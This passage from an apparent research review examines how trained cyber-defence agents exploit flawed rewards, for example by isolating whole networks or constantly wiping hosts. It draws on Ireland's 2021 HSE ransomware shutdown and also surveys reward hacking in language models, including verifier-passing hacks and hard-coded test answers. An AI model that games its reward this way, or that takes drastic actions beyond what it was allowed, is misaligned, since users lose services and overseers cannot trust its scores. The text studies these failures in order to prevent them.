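If the simulator sets no limit on decoys, a defender could place one at each of 100 steps. It would lose 2,000 points on the experts' list. On the first language-model list, it would gain 2,000 points immediately and another 10,100 in recurring rewards, or 12,100 in total. The standard attacker's most damaging action takes 50 points from the defender, so repeating it at every step would take away only 5,000, and the defender could finish with a large positive score on a network under continuous, successful attack.

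Training did not go that far. Before the attacker first did serious damage, decoys made up 39.5% of this defender's actions against an aggressive attacker and 35.1% against a stealthy one. Against the standard attacker, the defender rewarded for placing decoys placed substantially more of them than the baseline defender but protected the network for less time. In 95% of episodes, it held off the first damage for more than 11 steps, compared with 15 for the baseline. With 50 test episodes, those figures depend on the two or three worst episodes, so the difference may not be reliable. The second list, which penalizes placing decoys, gave better results than the baseline against both the stealthy attacker (18 steps against 13) and the aggressive one (15 against 10).

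A designer could use the same mechanism to penalize every step that a host spends offline, but reconnecting the host would have to cancel the penalty. In the formula that Mukherjee and colleagues give, a recurring reward continues to the end of the episode unless a later action cancels it. In their first language-model list, removing a decoy adds −2 per step, which offsets the +2 for placing it. In the second list, placing a decoy adds −0.5 per step, and removing it does not offset that penalty. If isolation were penalized in this way, the defender would keep losing reward after it reconnected the host, so the penalty would give it no reason to reconnect.

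### Flaws that the price lists share

All of these lists penalize particular actions and the attacker's progress, but none has a term for availability, meaning whether people can reach the services they need. In Tholl and colleagues' simulator, the defender loses 10 points each time the attacker disrupts the operational server, but only 0.5 for disconnecting it, either once or per step. The factory that depends on the server stops in both cases. Disconnection also makes the attacker's disruption fail, so the defender can avoid the 10-point penalty by causing the outage itself.

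Neither Yawning Titan nor CAGE Challenge 2 simulates users whose work counts towards the score, so the scores do not directly measure how much the defender disrupts that work. In CAGE Challenge 4, the defender loses points when users cannot work, even if the reason is that the defender is restoring their host.

Some penalties stop while the harm continues. Yawning Titan gives the defender a 5-point bonus for reconnecting a node, whether the node was offline for one step or 400. The bonus gives the defender some reason to bring the node back, but there is no penalty for waiting, and reconnecting exposes the node to attack again. The scoring does avoid a more obvious loophole, since a defender that repeatedly isolated and reconnected the same node to collect the bonus would lose 5 points each time.

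Limits on penalties can also distort the defender's choice. In Yawning Titan, the penalty for losing an entire network is 100 points, the same as for isolating ten nodes. On a large network, a defender that needs to isolate more than ten nodes to stop an attack may score better by letting the attacker win. Acuto and colleagues similarly found that repairing nodes scored better on small networks even when the defender went on to lose, while on large networks the defender survived longer and accumulated penalties from more heavily penalized actions. The 30% threshold has a related effect, because the defender receives no penalty when an attacker stays below it.

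The relative penalties for different actions also vary widely. The penalty for isolating a node is ten times the penalty for restoring one in Yawning Titan, but between a fifth and a half of it in Tholl and colleagues' extension, if the isolation penalty applies once. The ratio is therefore 20 to 50 times higher in Yawning Titan. Designers also disagree about whether to reward inaction. Doing nothing earns 0.5 points in Yawning Titan, carries no penalty in CAGE Challenge 2, and incurs an immediate 5-point penalty on both of the language model's lists.

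Bates and colleagues call Yawning Titan's values arbitrary and found no clear justification for them. They say the value they chose for their own decoy action is arbitrary too, except that they judged a decoy to be less disruptive to a node than restoring it. There is probably no single correct ratio, since the harm from disconnecting a machine depends on who uses it and when. The values still affect what defenders learn. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) found that training in CAGE Challenge 2 was sensitive to both the size of the penalties and their size relative to each other.

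Finally, the simulator may not apply the reward function as written. Emerson and colleagues found that only certain types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised host in CAGE Challenge 2. The defender's observations also sometimes did not show that the attacker had exploited a host. A defender trained in that version could have earned a good score by blocking the exploits that carried a penalty and ignoring the others. Emerson and colleagues think the bugs probably influenced defenders' strategies, and released a corrected version of the simulator.

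## Irreversible costs and when a shutdown is justified

A defender's action can be irreversible in two senses. It can make a change that nobody can undo, such as wiping a disk that has no backup. It can also make a change that is easy to undo but causes lasting harm. For example, an administrator can reconnect a file server in seconds, but staff do not get back the eight hours they spent without access to their files.

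Isolation is usually irreversible only in the second sense. Yawning Titan lets the defender reconnect a host, as does Tholl and colleagues' extension of CAGE Challenge 2. In a simulator with no action for reconnecting, isolation would be irreversible in the first sense too. Restoring a real host can also be less reversible than it looks, because it may delete whatever users have saved since the last backup.

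Whether an action looks reversible depends on what the simulator records. If the state includes only which connections are open, isolating a host and then reconnecting it restores the earlier state exactly, with no record of the outage. If the state also includes the total hours of lost service, no sequence of actions can restore the earlier state, because that total can only rise. A recurring penalty for the outage has the same effect in the reward, because reconnecting the host doesn't undo the penalties already given.

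### How lasting costs drop out of the reward

Even a well-chosen recurring penalty covers only the harm that occurs before the episode ends. Suppose a defender shuts down a network after step 90 of a 100-step episode, and recovery would take 200 steps. The penalty then applies to only 10 of the 200 steps of outage. Hicks and colleagues warn that bounded episodes prevent an agent from learning about anything beyond the episode's end and bias it towards short-term wins. If the defender can tell how far the episode has run, it may learn that shutdowns near the end are penalized less.

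The simulator then resets the network, reconnecting every host, restoring every wiped disk and clearing any backlog of work. This undoes even actions that are irreversible in the first sense, so the defender never has to operate in the network it left behind.

Recovery can also be unrealistically quick within an episode. Hicks and colleagues point out that isolating hosts or restoring services may take seconds, minutes or longer in a real network, and that these tasks can overlap. In the standard formalism, every step has the same length. A defender that can reconnect a host in one step is never trained on outages that continue after it decides to end them.

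Discounting reduces the weight of the remaining harms by an amount that depends on how much real time a step represents. With γ = 0.99, a harm loses half its weight every 69 steps. If a step lasts an hour, harm a day later keeps about 79% of its weight. If a step lasts a minute, the same harm is 1,440 steps away and keeps about one two-millionth of its weight. A designer who shortens the steps for realism without adjusting γ can therefore remove almost all the weight of an outage the next day.

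Finally, the simulation may not include the people a shutdown would harm. Even if it includes simulated users and the reward counts their failed requests, a web page that doesn't load counts as much as a medical scan that is unavailable before surgery, unless the designer weights them differently.

### Ireland's health service in May 2021

Security staff sometimes disconnect whole networks, and they can be right to do so. The best-documented example may be from the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service and had 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 devices.

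PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the HSE, gives the timeline. An employee opened an infected spreadsheet on 18 March 2021. The attacker stayed in the network for eight weeks and then, at about 01:00 on 14 May, launched ransomware, which encrypts files so that their owner cannot use them. Hospitals began reporting failures at 02:50. HSE staff found encrypted servers in the data centre at 04:36, and on a call that began at 05:10 they decided to cut all the network's internal and external connections.

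The shutdown affected every HSE system, encrypted or not, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). Radiotherapy stopped at five centres. Hospitals could still take X-rays, but staff could not look up earlier images or share new ones across the network. They kept records on paper and later had to enter them into the restored systems. The HSE reported that some data could not be recovered.

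The HSE had decrypted 47% of its servers after one month and 94% after two. By 21 September, 130 days after the attack, it had restored about 99% of its applications. In a cyber gym with hourly steps, a 100-step episode that began with the shutdown would have ended on 18 May, with 97% of the 130 days remaining.

The Comptroller and Auditor General puts the HSE's spending in 2021 at €37 million in running costs and €14 million in capital costs. Those figures exclude the voluntary hospitals, which are separate bodies within the public system. They also exclude the time staff spent on repairs, paper records and catching up, which the HSE never costed. In a letter to a member of parliament, the HSE (2025) said it had invested about €102 million in cybersecurity since the attack. The HSE (2024) had earlier given the same sum as the total cost to date, including legal costs, so the figure probably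 covers both damage and improvements that the network needed anyway.

If the HSE could not put a price on lost staff time after the event, the designer of a simulator might understandably leave it out.

These totals combine the effects of the attack and the shutdown. HSE managers told PwC that the ransomware had encrypted 80% of the IT environment, so much of the outage would have happened without the shutdown. The effects of disconnection are clearer at the voluntary hospitals that the auditor describes as moderately affected. Their own systems generally still worked, and their main problems arose because the HSE had removed access to national systems. One hospital brought in outside specialists, who confirmed that the ransomware had not affected it, and it resumed critical radiotherapy within the first week.

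The recovery also depended on luck. On 20 May, the attacker published a key that decrypted the files, although the HSE had paid no ransom. PwC think that recovery would otherwise have taken considerably longer and that some data would have been lost for good, because the HSE copied its backups to offline tape only periodically. The attacker thus largely determined whether the encryption could be reversed, whereas the restore action in a cyber gym involves no such uncertainty.

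PwC call the shutdown the "most pragmatic" response to ransomware that was spreading through an open network. The HSE could not realistically isolate only part of the network, because the network had few internal barriers and the HSE had never planned or rehearsed a partial shutdown. PwC's judgement of the 05:10 decision seems fair, but it depends on how poor the other options were by then.

Two connected organisations had better options because they acted earlier. Beaumont Hospital in Dublin spotted suspicious activity, warned the HSE on 12 May and blocked the attack before the ransomware ran. The Department of Health received a warning from its monitoring company on 13 May and installed a security tool that stopped the ransomware on most of its systems. On 14 May it shut down some services and cut access to others, including email, while it assessed the damage. Email was back on 20 May.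 The department's direct costs were about €650,000, and Beaumont estimated its own at €512,000. Both organisations are far smaller than the HSE, so the amounts are not directly comparable with the HSE's costs. PwC concluded that a similar response by the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption.

### How current guidance approaches containment

In April 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) replaced its 2012 guide to incident response with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The new guide defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding and does not prescribe a particular measure for each kind of attack. Responders should first verify that an incident has occurred, then estimate its severity and how urgently they need to act.

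Nelson and colleagues suggest several criteria for choosing a measure, including the type of incident and risk factors such as how critical the affected systems are, how far the attack has progressed, how it affects operations and data, and how recoverable the damage is. They also consider how long the measure will last, distinguishing an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours, a temporary workaround that lasts up to two weeks, and a permanent solution.

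The reward functions of cyber gyms include some of these factors. The larger penalties for servers in CAGE Challenge 2, for instance, reflect how critical a machine is. But a one-off penalty for isolation doesn't depend on how long the isolation lasts, and few published reward functions include recoverability.

Nelson and colleagues also suggest that organisations automate some containment, and their examples are narrow: quarantining malware, moving one compromised machine to an isolated repair network, or halting an infected container (a self-contained software package). They note that an organisation's leaders may hold authority over high-impact responses, such as shutting down critical services, and that its policy should specify who may disconnect systems. A defender that can isolate the whole network has more authority than any of their examples of automation would give it.

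Some organisations let an attacker continue in a controlled environment to gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that this delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain more access or compromise other systems, but they give no formula for weighing that danger against the disruption from acting too soon.

### The value of an hour's investigation

This example uses invented amounts to show how the two can be weighed. An organisation receives an alert that signals a real attack with probability *p*. Shutting down the network costs €2.4 million, whether or not the attack is real, and stops the attack completely. An unchecked attack costs €20 million.

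Ignoring the alert has an expected cost of 20*p* million, so shutting down is better when 20*p* > 2.4, or *p* > 0.12. If these are the only two options, the organisation should shut down its network even if seven out of eight such alerts are false.

Now add a third option. An investigation takes an hour and settles whether the attack is real. If it is, the attacker does another €1 million of damage during that hour and the organisation then shuts down, for a total of €3.4 million. If the alert is false, the organisation loses nothing. The expected cost is 3.4*p* million, which is lower than the cost of an immediate shutdown when

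*p* < 2.4/3.4 ≈ 0.71.

| Probability that the attack is real | Ignore | Shut down at once | Investigate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | €1.0m | €2.4m | €0.17m |
| 0.30 | €6.0m | €2.4m | €1.02m |
| 0.90 | €18.0m | €2.4m | €3.06m |

Between 0.12 and 0.71, shutting down looks right only if nobody considers investigating. Investigation is valuable because it leaves the later choice open. The organisation can still shut down an hour later, but after an immediate shutdown it cannot recover the €2.4 million if the alert proves false. (Some researchers build defenders around this choice of when to stop watching and intervene.)

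The calculation assumes that a shutdown after confirmation still stops the remaining loss. Suppose instead that this later shutdown fails one time in ten, and that the organisation bears the full €20 million as well as the €2.4 million each time it fails. The expected cost of investigating a real attack then rises from €3.4 million to €5.3 million, and the threshold falls from 0.71 to 0.45.

The attacker's speed affects the threshold in the same way. If the attacker does €*D* million of damage during the investigation, the threshold is 2.4/(2.4 + *D*). Fast-moving ransomware that does €10 million of damage in that hour lowers it to 0.19. At €17.6 million, the threshold falls to 0.12 and investigation has no value, because investigating a real attack then costs as much as ignoring it.

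An investigation can also reach the wrong answer. After Beaumont's warning, HSE staff investigated the suspicious activity on 13 May and concluded that Beaumont was attacking the HSE, when the attack was coming from the HSE's own servers. If an investigation dismisses one real attack in ten, the threshold in the example is about 0.47. By 04:36 the next morning, the HSE had confirmed that ransomware was encrypting its servers, so *p* was practically 1 and a shutdown was better than further investigation at any of these thresholds.

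Suppose instead that the organisation can shut down, investigate for an hour, and reconnect, at a total cost of €0.2 million if the alert is false. The expected cost is then 2.4*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), which is lower than 3.4*p* when *p* exceeds about 0.17. So drastic action on weak evidence is much easier to justify when someone will check the evidence and reverse the action promptly. A defender that isolates every host and never reconnects them gives up this advantage.

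### When a shutdown counts as reward hacking

Suppose a designer trains a defender on this example but leaves the €2.4 million out of the reward. An immediate shutdown then appears to cost nothing, while investigating costs *p* million and ignoring the alert costs 20*p* million, so the shutdown has the lowest apparent cost whenever *p* is above zero. When one alert in a hundred is real, the shutdown actually costs the organisation about 70 times as much as investigating would.

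This suggests that a drastic action is a hack when it scores best only because the reward omits costs that the designers care about. We can test this by adding the missing costs to every option and comparing the options again, using only the evidence the defender had at the time. At *p* = 0.3, the shutdown scores worse than investigation once its cost is included, so it was a hack. At *p* = 0.9, it still scores better, so it was justified, even though the reward that produced it was wrong. The same test applies when the reward includes a cost but greatly understates it.

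Judging a shutdown by the evidence available at the time distinguishes reward hacking from bad luck. One in ten alerts with *p* = 0.9 is false, and a defender that shuts down the network in response to one wastes €2.4 million without exploiting anything. A defender that shuts down the network at the start of every episode would have made the right choice for the HSE on the morning of 14 May, but it would also have shut down the HSE's hospital systems on every quiet day before that. A policy therefore has to pass the test across all the situations it encounters, weighted by how often they occur.

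A shutdown can be compared only with other actions that the defender could have taken. If a simulator offers whole-network isolation but no narrower containment, a shutdown may be the best available response to a fast attack, as PwC thought it was for the HSE. The remedy is to add narrower containment actions, because a larger penalty for isolation would only make the defender let the attack continue.

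Omitted costs can also make a shutdown look worse than it is. The HSE's attacker stole patient data as well as encrypting files. If a reward has no penalty for stolen data, a defender may score best by keeping a network online while an attacker copies its records, which is also reward hacking by the same criterion.

Designers rarely know the missing costs precisely, but they can calculate how large those costs must be to change the result. At *p* = 0.3, investigating first is better than an immediate shutdown if the shutdown costs more than about €0.43 million. A designer who is unsure whether a shutdown would cost €2 million or €5 million can still be confident that it would exceed this threshold.

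## Why training finds the shutdown policy and keeps it

A defender has to discover mass isolation by trial and error, even when the reward ranks it above every other policy. In the ten-host model, where mass isolation returns 100 and good selective play returns 97, the defender can discover it with a single action. Once the defender has settled on that action, almost nothing in its experience would change its behaviour.

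### The first shutdown

PPO and A2C are policy-gradient methods. They run the current policy for a while, then adjust its parameters θ so that actions with better results than expected become more likely. For an action *a* in state *s*, the basic update is

θ ← θ + α · *A* · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*).

The gradient term is the direction that makes the action more probable, and α is the learning rate. *A* is the advantage, which is the return that followed the action minus the return the learner expected from that state. That expected return usually comes from a second learned function, the value estimate.

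Suppose the defender starts by acting at random and gets an average return of 40. In one episode, it happens to isolate all ten hosts at step 1 and leaves them offline. The return is 100, so the advantage of isolating is 100 − 40 = +60.

A defender choosing at random from 32 actions picks "isolate all" about 62 times in 20 episodes. Most of these isolations don't last, because the defender soon reconnects something. But an isolation that keeps the attacker out for ten steps increases the number of clean steps from about four to ten, a gain of 6 points. Reconnecting has a negative advantage because an isolated network already earns the maximum reward. As training makes reconnecting rarer, each isolation lasts longer and earns more.

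Selective defence improves much more slowly than the shutdown policy. Suppose that restoring the right host at the right moment keeps the network clean for two more steps before the defender, still acting mostly at random, loses it again. The advantage of that action is +2. If the returns of random play have a standard deviation of 15, it takes about 56 episodes for the standard error of their average to fall to 2 points, the size of the advantage. A gain of 60 from shutdown is four standard deviations, so it stands out in a single episode.

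The size of the advantage also determines how far the policy moves. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per action, and each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. One update then multiplies the odds of the chosen action against any other by e^(αA), where α is the step size and A is the advantage. With α = 0.01, the odds of isolating rise by 82% and those of the correct restore by 2%. PPO discourages large jumps, typically by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one batch of episodes. Even at 20% per batch, the probability of isolation would go from 1 in 32 to near certainty in about 19 batches.

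### Why a perfect return is hard to leave

As the defender isolates more often, the value estimate climbs towards 100 and the advantages change.

| Stage of training | Value estimate | Advantage of mass isolation | Advantage of a good selective episode | Advantage of a random episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | +60 | +57 | 0 |
| Midway | 70 | +30 | +27 | −30 |
| Settled | 100 | 0 | −3 | −60 |

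At the start of training, random play almost never produces a good selective episode, although one would have almost as large an advantage as a shutdown. By the end, the baseline is 100, so training no longer reinforces the shutdown. It can't reinforce an alternative either, because no episode can return more than 100. A selective episode that returns 97 has an advantage of −3, so the update makes its actions less likely, and a lucky one that returns 100 has an advantage of zero.

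The advantage of −3 holds only if the defender can still defend a connected network. After a shutdown, there are no intrusions to detect and no infected hosts to restore. If the defender isolates everything at step 1 in 99% of episodes, it encounters attacks in only one episode in 100. With so little practice, it may lose any skill it had as training changes its parameters. An episode in which it leaves the network connected might then return 40 instead of 97, with an advantage of −60.

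A defender that has learned to shut down the network can keep doing so even after a designer corrects the reward, because it hasn't yet learned to play selectively. With the worked example's charge of 0.01 per isolated host per step, selective play returns 97 and mass isolation returns 90. But if the defender's unskilled play returns only 40, reconnecting the network has an advantage of −50. A new defender has the same problem if its random play returns 40. The charge would have to exceed 0.06 to make isolation worse than random play, ignoring any charges that random play itself incurs. The half-trained defender in the worked example also needed a higher charge because its alternative to isolation was weak.

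Under the original reward, learning selective defence first does not permanently prevent the shutdown policy either. The value estimate is then 97, and isolating everything at step 1 has an advantage of +3. Isolating everything later has an advantage of 0.03 for each remaining step. These advantages are small but always positive, so training still favours the shutdown.

Several theoretical papers use bandits, tasks with a few actions and no changing state, to study how policy-gradient methods get stuck. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) examines the baseline, the number these methods subtract from the return to get the advantage. A low baseline makes an agent likely to repeat whatever it has already tried, which the paper calls committal behaviour, while a high one makes it more likely to try other actions. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves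 that an algorithm can reliably reach the best policy only if it commits slowly to inferior actions. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the value function as the baseline can guarantee convergence to the best policy.

"Best" in these results means best for the reward that the agent receives, which in the ten-host model is the shutdown.

### What more exploration can change

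A common way to keep an agent exploring is an entropy bonus, which adds β times the entropy of the policy to the objective. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. If we treat mass isolation and selective play as two options, the policy that maximises return plus bonus chooses them with odds of

e^((100 − 97)/β) to 1.

The odds favour the shutdown by about 20 to 1 when β = 1, 2.7 to 1 when β = 3, and 1.35 to 1 when β = 10. No bonus of this kind makes selective play more likely than the shutdown. A large bonus would also ruin selective play by making the defender act more randomly everywhere.

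The defender can collect the bonus even while the network is offline. Once it has isolated every host, it earns the same reward whether it monitors, analyses, restores or does nothing, so it can choose among these actions at random as long as it doesn't reconnect anything.

A designer could also block the isolation action in some episodes, forcing the defender to practise against attacks. Under the original reward, the defender would learn to score 97 on a connected network, but it would still gain 3 points by isolating whenever it could. Exploration can move a defender away from a policy that scores worse than the alternatives, but shutdown is the highest-scoring policy under this reward. With the 0.01 penalty, practice would change the outcome, because a practised defender would gain 7 points by staying connected.

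### Training on groups of samples

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers use mainly to train language models, does without a learned value estimate. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group average. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, give the advantage of answer *i* as

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)/(σ + ε),

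where *r̄* and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a small constant that can prevent division by zero. Some versions, including the one in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), subtract the mean but don't divide by σ.

To apply this to the ten-host model, treat each episode as one answer and sample eight at a time.

| Group of eight episodes | Advantage of each shutdown | Advantage of each other episode |
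|---|---|---|
| One shutdown (100), seven random (40) | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| Seven shutdowns (100), one selective (97) | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| Eight shutdowns (100) | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by σ removes the size of the difference. In the middle row, the selective episode fell only 3 points short, but it gets the same advantage that a random episode returning 40 would get in its place. Without the division, the advantages would be about −2.6 for the selective episode and −52.5 for the random one.

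In the last row, the reward stops training the policy, because *ExTra* (2026) proves that a group with identical rewards contributes no gradient from the reward. If the designer included a separate penalty for moving away from a reference model, that penalty still applies and may pull the policy back towards its earlier behaviour.

Researchers generally treat groups with identical rewards as wasted computation. *DAPO* (2025) reports that prompts on which every answer is correct become more common as training proceeds, and its method keeps sampling until the batch contains only groups with both correct and incorrect answers. If a policy succeeds with probability *p*, getting at least one success and one failure takes an average of 1/*p* + 1/(1 − *p*) − 1 samples. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) puts this at about 10.1 for *p* = 0.1. If a defender scores 100 by shutting down the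 network in 99% of episodes and scores lower in the rest, a mixed group takes about 100 samples on average. The update would then make the lower-scoring exception less likely, so the extra sampling would reinforce the shutdown policy.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes another method, which computes advantages from the policy's entropy when all rewards are equal. This keeps the parameters updating, but entropy doesn't indicate whether anyone can use the network.

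### Why risk aversion makes it worse

Security teams worry about rare disasters, so it seems prudent to train a defender on its worst episodes instead of its average. A standard measure of performance in those episodes is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean return over the worst fraction of episodes. Bates and colleagues used it to evaluate trained defenders, averaging the number of nodes lost over the worst 5% of episodes.

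Mass isolation returns 100 in every episode, so its CVaR (the average return over the worst 5% of episodes) is also 100. The selective policy averages 97 overall and about 93 in its worst 5% of episodes, so it trails mass isolation by 3 points on mean return and by about 7 on CVaR.

A penalty that prevents mass isolation when the designer maximises the mean return can also fail when the designer is risk-averse. With a recurring penalty of 0.005 per isolated host per step, mass isolation scores 95 on both measures. The selective policy has a mean return of 97 but a CVaR of 93, so a designer who maximises CVaR gets mass isolation. Preventing this would take a penalty above about 0.007, compared with 0.003 for the mean.

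Clustered intrusions widen the gap further. Suppose one episode in 20 has 60 bad steps and the rest have none. The mean return is still 97, but the worst 5% of episodes return 40, and the charge would have to exceed 0.06. The problem is applying CVaR to a score that ignores users. On the true score, mass isolation earns 0 in every episode, so its CVaR is also 0.

Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, combined CVaR with explicit limits on disruption in CAGE Challenge 4. One limit allowed 50 restore actions per episode, as a proxy for downtime. A defender trained with the disruption limits alone exceeded that limit in 0.3% of episodes, while one that also used CVaR and several other components exceeded it in 13.8%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of CVaR, but it provides no evidence that focusing on the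 worst episodes protects availability.

### Stronger optimisation and sudden shifts

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how reward hacking depends on an agent's ability. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude and, in some tasks, also varied training time, action precision or observation quality.

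Optimising the proxy lowered the true reward for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly as the agents' neural networks grew, and the agents' behaviour changed qualitatively. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy measured average speed. Agents with small networks let cars merge from an on-ramp, which slowed the highway slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the merging cars and left them on the ramp. This raised the average speed because most cars were already on the highway. A defender that disconnects a few users to improve a network-wide security score does much the same thing.

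Some Atari agents learned a strategy even closer to the shutdown policy. The proxy rewarded them for keeping a plane alive with as little shooting as possible, and they exploited a simulator bug that stopped the plane at the beginning of the level.

Pan and colleagues also found that the proxy and the true reward were usually positively correlated, even where hacking occurred. In one Atari task, both rewards rose early in training before the true reward began to fall, so a designer who checked only the early results would have seen no problem.

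The results on neural network size may not apply to mass isolation. The traffic hack appeared only in larger neural networks, but a shutdown takes one action, so even a very small network could learn it. Size seems more relevant to partial hacks, such as isolating a single exposed web server, because the defender first has to work out where the attacks come from.

### How hacks spread during training

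Most of the recent evidence on how hacks spread comes from language models trained with automatic checks, or verifiers. A verifier might run a program against a few tests, and a hack is an answer that passes the check but fails the real task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) provides a simple test environment in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and writes both the solution and the test file. The true answer is easy to check, so researchers can count hacks exactly.

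Moya and colleagues analysed how the share of hacks changes when the verifier stays fixed. Let *p* be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer and *q* the share of accepted answers that are hacks. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the probability of a correct answer is *p*(1 − *q*). Suppose *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The average reward rises by half, but correct answers fall from 48% to 36%.

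Their equations identify two forces behind the growth of *q*:

- **Hack bias** arises because hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted answers. Other things being equal, a larger share produces a stronger push towards more hacks.
- **Leakage** occurs when learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also shifts the model towards hacks. It can also run the other way and slow their growth.

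A defender might show something like leakage if learning to disconnect an infected machine also made it more likely to disconnect healthy ones.

In small simulated tasks, the effect of training depended on what share of accepted answers were hacks at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment made hacking easy, since the prompts contained a wrong answer with the right ending and earlier training had included hacks. But the verifier rewarded hacks and correct answers equally. In the ten-host model, the hack earns more reward than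 good defence, so the pressure towards it should be stronger.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from the training record alone whether accepted answers are wrong, because the record would look the same either way. Detecting hacks therefore requires outside knowledge of what counts as correct. For a network defender, some of that knowledge is easy to supply, because anyone who knows that offline hosts are a loss can count them.

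Li and colleagues show that GRPO reinforces a hack most strongly while it is rare. In a group of 16 answers to a programming problem, a hack has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only accepted answer, but 0.25 if 15 are accepted. They tested this by allocating a limited number of reliable checks in different ways, starting from a model that hacked in about a quarter of its answers. Checking the groups with the fewest accepted answers first brought hacking close to zero within about ten training steps. Checking accepted answers at random used about twice as many checks but left the hacking rate at 46–56% late in training.

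The size of the penalty for hacks also mattered. If a group contains only hacks and ordinary failures, giving both the same score makes all the rewards equal, so the group has no effect on training. Scoring hacks below ordinary failures makes training discourage hacking.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on programming problems to study when hacking takes over. They define its onset as the first training step where at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. A higher initial rate of hacking didn't always lead to an earlier onset, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed. In one environment, programs with hard-coded answers were at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that passed the visible tests, but the hard-coded ones eventually dominated.

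Sampling more answers per prompt could make reward hacking start earlier, probably because it makes a rare hack easier to find. If one answer in 100 is a hack, a group of 16 answers contains at least one about 15% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47%. In the ten-host model, larger groups would hardly affect mass isolation, which random play finds anyway, but they could help the defender find a partial hack sooner.

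Deng and colleagues delayed the onset of hacking in real training by changing the order of the problems. They used a simulator fitted to earlier runs to choose four orderings, which delayed hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings. Putting easy problems first tended to make hacking start earlier. They suggest this is because the hard problems then come later, when correct answers are too rare to compete with hacks. Training a defender on weak attackers first and strong ones later might also make hacking start earlier, because strong attackers lower the return of selective play but leave the return of a shutdown at 100.

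## What trained and tested defenders have been found to do

Published studies describe some trained defenders that wipe machines at almost every step, and some language models with containment tools that cut off healthy systems along with infected ones. No published study appears to document the more extreme case of a trained defender that isolates, blocks or shuts down every machine in its network. Such a case may well exist in a thesis, a code repository or the issue tracker of a cyber gym, because researchers rarely write papers about failed training runs.

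### Why a full shutdown could go unreported

Most published experiments could not have produced a shutdown. CAGE Challenge 2 has no isolation action, and researchers who use Yawning Titan can turn its isolation action off. *Less is more?* (2025), a study of reward functions in Yawning Titan, states "We do not use node isolation", although the defender's observations still have entries for isolated nodes. Bates and colleagues also left isolation out of their larger study of reward functions.

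Acuto and colleagues let their defenders isolate hosts, as did Tholl and colleagues, but both groups reported scores without saying how often the defenders used the action. Such omissions seem common. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* notes that researchers have paid little attention to how defenders behave beyond their performance on the task. A defender could therefore have shut down its network in a published experiment without anyone mentioning it.

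Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) write in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that they know of no defender in use on a live network that learned its responses by reinforcement learning. Organisations do automate some responses, but with playbooks, which are fixed rules that isolate or wipe a machine when a known sign of attack appears.

### A perfect score from constant restoring

The closest published result comes from Bates and colleagues, who trained defenders in Yawning Titan. When the attacker moved first, these defenders earned a return of 100 by restoring a node at every step. The network was a chain of 2 to 50 nodes with one entry point. For each combination of reward function, network size and turn order, they trained 25 defenders and ran each one for 1,000 episodes.

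These defenders did nothing but restore nodes, which is a drastic action on a real machine. But the attacker took a node in about 90 of the 100 steps, so about 90 of the restores removed an intruder and only about 10 wiped a healthy node. Even a small penalty for restoring would make those 10 restores a mistake. The other 90 would still be the best choice unless wiping a machine did more harm than leaving an attacker on it.

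To count intrusions that the defender clears before the simulator computes the reward, Bates and colleagues introduced a ground-truth score. For step *t* it is

Score(*t*) = max(*m*_intra, *m*_end),

where *m*_intra is the number of compromised nodes partway through the step and *m*_end is the number at the end. If the attacker holds three nodes partway through and the defender then restores one, the score is 3, although only two compromised nodes remain when the simulator computes the reward. Lower scores are better.

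The defenders that constantly restored nodes had a ground-truth score of 0.9. If the defender moved before the attacker and restored the infected node at every step, the attacker would hold a new node at the end of 90% of steps. The number of intrusions and the ground-truth score would stay the same, but the return would be about 10 instead of 100.

### Five rewards compared

Bates and colleagues used the ground-truth score to compare defenders trained on five rewards. The table gives their results for PPO defenders that could scan the network, restore a node or place a decoy. The number of compromised nodes is an average over all network sizes and turn orders, and the number of restores is per 100 steps.

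| Reward at each step | Compromised nodes | Restores, attacker first | Restores, defender first |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if the attacker holds no node | 2.69 | 100 | 0.6 |
| +1 if it holds none, −1 if it holds all | 2.00 | 100 | 32.7 |
| −1 if it holds every node | 10.29 | 67.6 | 43.0 |
| −1 for each node it holds | 6.29 | 88.4 | 59.8 |
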